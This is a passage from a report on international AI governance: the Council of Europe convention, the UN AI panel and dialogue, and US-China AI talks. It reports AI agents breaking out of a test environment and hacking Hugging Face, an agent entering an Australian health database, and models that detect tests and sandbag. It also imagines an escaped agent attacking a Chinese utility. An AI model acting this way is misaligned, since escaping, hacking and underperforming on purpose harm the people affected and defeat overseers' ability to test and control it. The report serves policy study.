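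Its most useful idea is that competing companies and countries may refuse to share anything that makes their models more powerful, but they all gain from better ways to detect danger, just as competing airlines gain from sharing information about accidents. That is close to what Tegmark and Russell hoped for at Asilomar. But the document is a list of research topics, and nobody who signed up to it has to fund or carry out any of them.

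### Has shared science led to shared rules?

Shared science has influenced some regional rules. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign must be able to show that their tests measure what they are supposed to and that others can reproduce the results. Validity and reproducibility were both problems in the joint exercises.

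Governments in the network still have no shared rule, let alone one that includes China, and they still lack the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. Part of the reason is technical. Carbon dioxide can be measured in the same unit everywhere, but AI test results depend on how each institute runs the test. Three friendly institutes needed weekly meetings and each other's code before they could agree on how well a model did school arithmetic. Rival governments would find it even harder to agree, because each would suspect the other of testing its own models too leniently.

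Better tests would not be enough, however. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept and who should bear the burden of reducing it. The United States withheld its support from Bengio's report in the same month that Kratsios, in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI, and better tests would not have changed that position.

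The climate panel's history suggests that treaties can follow shared science, though slowly. The panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a framework convention two years later. They agreed on binding emissions limits only in 1997, and the United States never ratified them. The first full edition of Bengio's report is less than two years old, so governments have had little time to negotiate a treaty based on it. But developers now replace their best models within months, and a limit that took seven years to negotiate would have to apply to systems very different from those the scientists had studied.

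## The Council of Europe convention on AI

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. It is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it also produced the cybercrime treaty that Russell recommended as a template. The AI convention deals mainly with harm to people's rights from AI systems in use, and it barely covers the training of frontier models.

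### Negotiation and signature

A preparatory committee set out possible elements of a treaty in December 2021. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, then told a new committee to write one. Eleven non-member states joined the talks: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The EU also took part, and 68 representatives of industry and civil society attended as observers. China did not take part. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators.

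The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It gained ten signatories that day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. By October 2026 it had 21, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

| Group | Signatories |
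|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisations (1) | European Union |

None of the EU's 27 countries has signed the convention separately. Six of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate it, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

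#### Two ratifications out of five

The convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that condition was met. Eunews reported that when the convention opened for signature, the organisation's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped ratifications would follow quickly.

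The EU was the first to ratify, 20 months later, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no other ratifications.

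The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three member ratifications required. The convention still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from members. Even if all three arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention could not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States two months before the 2024 election. The Trump administration has left the signature in place but rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to seek ratification.

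### What a state must do

The convention places its duties on states, not directly on companies. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to have measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights from design to retirement. Each party must also seek to protect elections, courts and public debate from AI that would undermine them. A chapter of principles covers dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

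Most of these articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may decide that its existing laws on privacy and discrimination are already sufficient. The explanatory report permits this, as well as the use of administrative measures, guidance and court decisions in place of new legislation. It also states that the convention does not create any new human rights. A country with strong laws might therefore ratify the convention and change very little.

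The convention is more specific about remedies. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to look for fraud and wrongly accuses a family, as Dutch officials did in the childcare benefits scandal. A state party must have measures to document how such a system works and is used, and to give the family enough information to challenge the decision. The family must also be able to complain to a competent authority. These duties cover only systems that "significantly affect human rights", and each state decides what counts as significant.

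Article 16 requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring and written records, and must apply repeatedly over a system's life. They must also require testing before first use and after major changes, but only "where appropriate". A state may limit the detailed requirements to categories of system that it considers risky.

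The convention's strongest-sounding clause, in the same article, requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied. The explanatory report advises governments to reserve bans for unacceptable risks, and to review them in case they can later be lifted.

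The article does not mention extreme risks such as loss of control. A lawyer could still argue that the right to life covers them, since a system that might kill large numbers of people plainly threatens that right. No party has yet had a chance to test that reading.

#### Who checks

Each party must give one or more independent national bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance. These may be existing bodies, such as a data protection authority.

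The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which has no fixed timetable. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. It has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A state can leave the convention with little more than three months' notice.

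The convention resembles other human rights treaties more than arms control agreements. Public reporting can embarrass a government that ignores its citizens' rights, and those citizens may take it to court at home. A country could not use either method to find out whether another was secretly training a dangerous model.

### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, which include most frontier developers most of the time, each state can either apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create. The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

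The Treaty Database recorded declarations from only three signatories in October 2026:

- Norway will apply the duties to private companies.
- The EU will also apply them, by enforcing its AI Act against companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not describe.

A state that makes Ukraine's choice is still bound to address the risks, but has great freedom in how. The explanatory report says that voluntary measures can be enough. A government could therefore cite promises like the ones companies made in Seoul, even though several signatories missed the deadline for keeping them.

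### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons.

The exclusion for national security is looser. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so if an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same model, the state can exempt the agency's work but not the hospital's. Ordinary policing remains covered unless national security is at stake.

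The research exclusion matters most for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, once a system becomes available, it should in principle comply with the convention, including in how its makers designed and developed it.

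### A frontier model under the convention

If the convention is in force and a company starts to train a frontier model in a country that has made Norway's choice, the situation is close to the strictest case the text allows, because the government has agreed to apply every main duty to private companies.

| Stage | Does the convention apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No, because of the research exclusion | The company needs no permission and faces no limit on training compute |
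| Testing before release | Only if the tests could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | A trial on real job applicants, for example, would need safeguards |
| Public release | Yes | National rules must provide for risk assessment and, where appropriate, prior testing |
| Use by a welfare office | Yes | People whose rights it significantly affects can challenge decisions and complain |
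| Use by the army | No | Other international law still applies |

The exception for testing is the best argument that the convention could apply to dangerous development. If the company gave an unreleased model access to the internet, the model might break into other people's computers. That could violate their privacy, so the government would need measures to prevent it. It might require the company to run the test on an isolated network, or to postpone it until the safeguards were better. But either measure would regulate testing, and the company could keep training the model in the meantime.

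Two other articles still apply during research, but neither helps much. One calls on governments to enable controlled environments for testing AI under official supervision, as appropriate. The other directs the parties to exchange useful information about risks, including those that arise in research. A government that learned of an alarming result should therefore consider warning the others, but the convention does not expressly require the company that produced it to tell the government.

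A developer could also use a finished model internally for months, perhaps to help build its successor. The convention does not define "made available for use", so the developer could argue that the model was still part of its research. The convention is weakest on the kind of system Tegmark, Russell and Ord worried about, one that becomes dangerous before anyone sells it.

The duty to consider a moratorium would not stop the training either, because it concerns uses of AI. The convention lets parties protect people more than it requires, so a government that joined could still ban the training, as could one that had not joined.

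The company might still train its model differently if it expected to face strict rules when releasing it. But in the EU, those rules come from the AI Act, which applies whether or not the convention enters into force. In a country that made the same choice as Ukraine, even the rules on release might be voluntary.

### Concessions to win signatures

Critics complained that the negotiators had given away too much to attract countries outside Europe. During the talks, Euractiv reported that the United States wanted the treaty to leave out private companies unless a state chose to include them. The final compromise requires every state to take some action on companies but lets each state decide what action to take. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also links the treaty's treatment of public authorities and private companies to the setting in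 which states negotiated it. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who contributed to the drafting, told Reuters that negotiators had watered the text down into broad principles full of caveats. She objected particularly to the exemption for national security and the lighter treatment of companies.

Pejčinović Burić had taken a more favourable view in March 2024, when negotiators finished the draft, saying that it struck the right balance because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed. Defenders can also point out that a framework convention is meant to be a beginning. The drafters expected states that started with weak measures for companies to strengthen them over time, and the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. Their 1985 convention contained hardly any firm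 duties, but two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

The concessions have won signatures but few ratifications. The United States signed and then lost interest. The EU already had stricter rules, and Bosnia and Herzegovina has no frontier developer. But it is too early to call this a failure. The cybercrime convention, which had the same condition for entry into force, took 31 months to take effect. The AI convention would take about as long if it entered into force in April 2027. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention in 2006, five years after it opened, and new members are still joining. Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's treaty list for that month, and Kazakhstan joined in October.

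The critics are probably right that a firmer text would have protected people better from companies that use AI carelessly. But it might have made little difference to the training of frontier models, because the exclusion for research was more than a concession to Washington. The EU's AI Act contains a similar exclusion, and the convention's drafters set out to protect human rights, not to control how powerful AI becomes.

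The parties could later add a protocol on frontier development, like some of the draft treaties discussed in "Proposals for a binding limit on frontier AI". But they would struggle to bring in China, which would probably have to join the convention first. States that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force and only by invitation, which any existing party can veto.

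## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

All 193 members of the United Nations can take part in its discussions of AI, including the United States, China and the many states that had no part in the Bletchley summit or the Council of Europe's negotiations. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each member has one vote, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the climate-style body that Russell hoped for in *Human Compatible*. Neither body can make rules, and the United States, which led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, now objects to both.

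### The agreements of 2024

The Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and calls on governments not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes an appeal to close the digital gap "within and between nations". In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat James Kariuki later praised American leadership in AI governance, citing the resolution as an example.

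China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote and with American support. It dealt with capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a pointed phrase when the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

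Meanwhile António Guterres, the secretary-general, had asked an advisory body of 39 experts what the UN should do. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. They looked at seven international initiatives on AI, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and found that 118 of the UN's members had joined none of them. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that most of the 118 were developing countries. Only seven countries, all rich, had joined every initiative.

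The experts' recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. They also considered an international agency with powers to monitor states and enforce rules. They did not recommend creating one at that point, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

On 22 September, three days after the report came out, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on internet access, data and AI. In it, governments decided to create the panel and the dialogue, then spent most of the next year negotiating the details. They adopted the resulting resolution on 26 August 2025. The United States forced a vote on a different text at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, but let the AI resolution pass without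 a vote.

### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Anyone could apply, and the secretary-general then proposed a single list of candidates, balanced by region and gender, for the Assembly to appoint. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one.

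More than 2,600 people applied, according to AP (2026), and three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The list included two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The panel's first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report (see "The network of AI safety institutes and the shared scientific report"), and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

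On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and about 70 countries not voting. The United States had insisted on a vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

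The panel's main task is to publish an annual report summarising existing research. Its members may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger but may not tell governments how to respond. As with the International AI Safety Report, governments do not approve the text.

#### What the panel has published

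The panel's members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report at the start of July. The report describes AI as a technology that a few companies in two countries control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025.

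The members are blunt about safety. They write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. They also explain why governments find it hard to check a developer's claims:

- Developers design most of the safety tests themselves and choose which results to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
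- Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.
- Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and researchers have few good ways to test them, especially when several agents interact.

The panel's 40 members come from many countries, which could easily have made their report blander. They all affirm broad agreement with its findings, though none had to endorse every point. The two Chinese members and the Russian member therefore put their names to a warning about catastrophe that the governments meeting in New Delhi had left out of their declaration five months earlier.

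The panel's first brief followed on 21 September and concerned a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three were now present together in a real system. The panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they found that stopping this incident did not assure that people could stop the next one.

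Both documents came out quickly by UN standards. The brief appeared about two months after the incident. But unlike air accident investigators, the members had no power to question OpenAI's staff or demand its records.

Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed companies it was assessing. Governments set up the panel in a way that made such links likely. The Assembly asked the UN to support it from existing resources and invited contributions from states, foundations and private companies. Donations must be public and members must disclose their interests, but neither rule stops a donor with a stake in AI from paying for the work.

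### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Companies, researchers and campaigners also took part.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the meeting and the six months of consultations before it, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments alone ranked capacity-building as the most important topic, while most other groups put safety first. The delegates discussed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres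 run on renewable energy by 2030.

The meeting produced no declaration or treaty text. Its formal result is a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
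2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take sustained investment.
3. Governments and companies must respect human rights throughout the life of AI systems, and above all protect children.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

None of these is about loss of control over AI or AI's help with weapons, although safety had been one of the four themes and the panel had presented its warnings in the same hall. The delegates seem to have agreed most easily on what governments had ranked first.

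The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The 2025 resolution gives them a more ambitious task than their predecessors had, requiring them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

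### What the mandates leave out

Governments limited both bodies to "the non-military domain", and they tightened this limit during the negotiations. In June 2025 the United Nations draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe the Compact. By July the draft also applied it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept the wording. Autonomous weapons therefore stay with the talks in Geneva (see "The talks on a treaty against autonomous weapons"), although Guterres called for controls on them in his opening speech at the Dialogue.

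The panel's exclusion of military uses is awkward for frontier AI, because the same model can help a company repair its software and help an army attack someone else's. The panel can study how criminals use such a model but not how armed forces do. It therefore cannot examine the pursuit of military advantage, even if that is one of the main reasons two governments are racing to develop AI.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can set or enforce rules. Delegates at the Dialogue may discuss cooperation and share experience. The panel can't inspect a laboratory or declare a company's conduct unacceptable.

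The UN Security Council does have such power. It can impose duties on every member state, and in 2004 it required them all to outlaw attempts by terrorists to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it could restrict frontier developers only if the United States and China, which have most of them, agreed.

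### What governments want from the UN

The American government objects mainly to giving international bodies authority over AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised control of AI, as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace called it "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not been transparent in choosing the panel's members.

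The complaint about selection has some basis, since the Assembly had to accept or reject the secretary-general's list as a whole. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the panel has none, but it makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and some of the panel's supporters hope that it will.

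China, by contrast, wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In February 2026 its delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Capacity-building appeals to the developing countries whose votes China needs, and it does not restrict Chinese companies. China is also building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to establish it.

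The EU supports both UN bodies but cares most about the quality of the science. Its delegates have repeatedly asked for an independent panel, and in Geneva they warned against a race to the bottom.

For many developing countries, access to AI matters more than extreme risk. The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, wants international frameworks that guarantee them a fair part in shaping the rules. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for financing and measurable progress on promises governments had already made. A government that can't afford the computers to run a medical diagnostic model has little reason to devote its limited diplomatic effort to how models are trained in California.

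But access and safety overlap more than this contrast implies. The institutes' joint tests found weaker safeguards in languages other than English, a gap that mostly affects people in poorer countries. The panel's report adds that safeguards may miss local kinds of fraud, such as mobile money scams in East Africa. Most governments also have no staff who can test a frontier model, so money for capacity could pay for safety institutes as well as data centres. Rich countries could therefore conceivably share technology in return for poorer countries' support for safety rules, although nobody has yet put such a bargain to a vote.

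The votes so far show consensus wearing away.

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| American-led resolution, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote |
| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Adopted without a vote |
| Creation of the panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
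| Russian draft on the UN's role in AI, November 2026 (committee vote) | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining |

The last result is less bad than it looks. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the EU opposed the Russian text because it tried to influence the coming review before governments had discussed it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Most of these countries had voted for the panel nine months earlier. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to participate properly in the next Dialogue.

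### The climate route

Supporters of the panel often point to climate change, where a scientific report led to a treaty. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for a group of 134 developing countries, cites climate and biodiversity as cases where the right balance between science and politics led governments to act together.

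Two UN agencies set up the climate panel in 1988. Its first report, in August 1990, concluded that human activity was adding to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and would warm the planet. That December the General Assembly created a committee to negotiate a treaty, and the committee adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. More than 150 countries signed it in Rio de Janeiro the next month.

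Governments could agree so fast because they postponed the hardest question, whether to set binding limits on emissions. The convention left such limits out largely because the United States refused them, and the United States then ratified it within months. The convention did set a general goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and it required its parties to measure and report their emissions and to meet every year. In 1995 the parties decided that voluntary efforts were not enough, and two years later they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which bound rich countries to specific cuts.

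The table applies the same intervals to AI, counting from each panel's first report.

| Step | Climate | AI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| First report | August 1990 | July 2026 (actual) |
| Assembly opens treaty negotiations | December 1990 | November 2026 |
| Negotiators adopt a framework convention | May 1992 | April 2028 |
| Convention enters into force | March 1994 | February 2030 |
| Parties agree binding limits | December 1997 | November 2033 |
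| Binding limits enter into force | February 2005 | January 2041 |

AI is already behind the climate timetable, because the General Assembly has not opened negotiations on a treaty. In 1988 the Assembly asked the climate panel to suggest elements for a possible convention, so the panel's members were preparing for a treaty from the start. The resolution on AI does not mention a treaty. The first real opportunity for one is the review of the Global Digital Compact, but governments will begin there with "common understandings", which may be no firmer than a summit declaration.

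The American position has changed more than anything else. In 1992 the United States disliked binding limits but was willing to join a climate convention without them. Today it objects even to an AI panel that summarises research. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from both the climate convention and the climate panel.

Governments that want a treaty could go ahead without American consent, since the Assembly decides by majority. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a Russian proposal for a convention on cybercrime. The United States and the EU voted against, but both joined the negotiations to limit the damage, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the finished treaty without a vote. The split over the Russian text on AI is very similar, so it need not prevent a treaty. But the cybercrime convention took five years to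 write, even though every government claims to oppose criminals.

### The case for smaller groups

The table also supports the view that universal forums are too slow for AI. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued until November 2033, when an AI process moving at the pace of the climate talks would reach its first binding limits, the length would double at least twelve more times, making it more than 4,000 times as long. Nobody can extrapolate a trend that far with confidence, but even at a much slower rate, negotiators would be writing rules for systems that had long gone out of use.

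Besides being slow, the UN process requires more than 190 governments to agree on wording despite very different interests, and the Geneva summary shows how easily extreme risk can be left out of an agreed text. A limit on frontier training would mainly concern the United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the computing power the panel counted. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July 2026 meeting expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless those two countries cooperated on specific issues. One speaker compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without making the music.

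A small group of countries can make a rule quickly but may struggle to spread it. If the United States and China restricted large training runs, developers would have a reason to move to countries that had not agreed to any limits. Those countries would be more likely to cooperate if they had helped to write the rule, or at least trusted the evidence for it. The people harmed by an escaped AI agent may also live far from its developers. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

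Governments have combined the two approaches before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a committee of 18 countries in Geneva. Other governments won changes, including a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and in June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty by 95 votes to 4. It entered into force in March 1970, less than three years after the drafts were presented. Campaigners for "red lines" on AI (see "Proposals for a binding limit on frontier AI") have also taken their case to the UN, but no two rival powers have yet brought it a draft treaty on AI.

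## Talks between the United States and China

Tegmark, Russell and Ord all hoped that rivals would cooperate on AI. The most important rivals in frontier models are the United States and China, which have so far agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but the two governments' accounts of those meetings sometimes differ.

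### The Biden years

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged their countries' first official talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American officials said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese officials said that they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and that the UN should be the main forum for governing the technology.

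The two presidents got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting, in almost the same words. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, so only China's acceptance of it was new.

The Lima understanding is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar data and advise a president to launch within minutes. The president would then have to judge whether the machine was wrong, much as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but with less time.

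Official contacts on AI safety then halted for two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, September 2026).

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement as areas for more cooperation and does not mention AI. Five days later, in response to a question at a press briefing, a ministry spokesperson said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

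The United States and China signed no agreement on AI in Beijing. According to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, the two sides discussed working together on shared safety standards, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. That was a large omission, since those controls are China's main complaint about American AI policy.

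### Washington, September 2026

Warnings of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda by the time Xi came to Washington on 23 September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Earlier that week, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI; it was the first under Trump. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

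In public, Trump opposed restrictions on AI. He had called fears about AI a hoax earlier in September, and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Two days later, hours before his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice.

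Trump sounds quite different in the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the talks. According to that summary, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own summary by the next morning, so this account of his views came only from the Chinese side.

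Trump's claim about China's position was partly right. Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, but he did not propose slowing its development. Stan reports that Beijing had dismissed as fearmongering a proposal from within the AI industry to slow down. The two presidents disagreed much more about how seriously to speak of the danger than about whether to keep developing AI.

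The visit produced two written commitments, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the first the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence the three books discuss. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and places the two commitments seventh out of eight.

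The two governments planned another exchange on AI for November. Xinhua did not say in its report on the presidents' meeting that month whether the exchange had taken place.

#### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at an American company and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's computers. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and would have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. If American officials could quickly explain what had happened and how to stop the agent, China would be less likely to retaliate.

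The United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements for nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The 1971 agreement specified what each side had to report. The September texts on AI do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or specify who will answer. They also do not require companies to report incidents to their own governments, so a government may have nothing to pass on.

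Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because a full report could reveal what an unreleased model can do or which weaknesses it found in foreign software. A channel is useful only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two militaries promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

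### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. This was a change from two months earlier, when he had wanted his own Justice Department to be the only guardrail.

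The next day Bessent gave a more definite account, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview.

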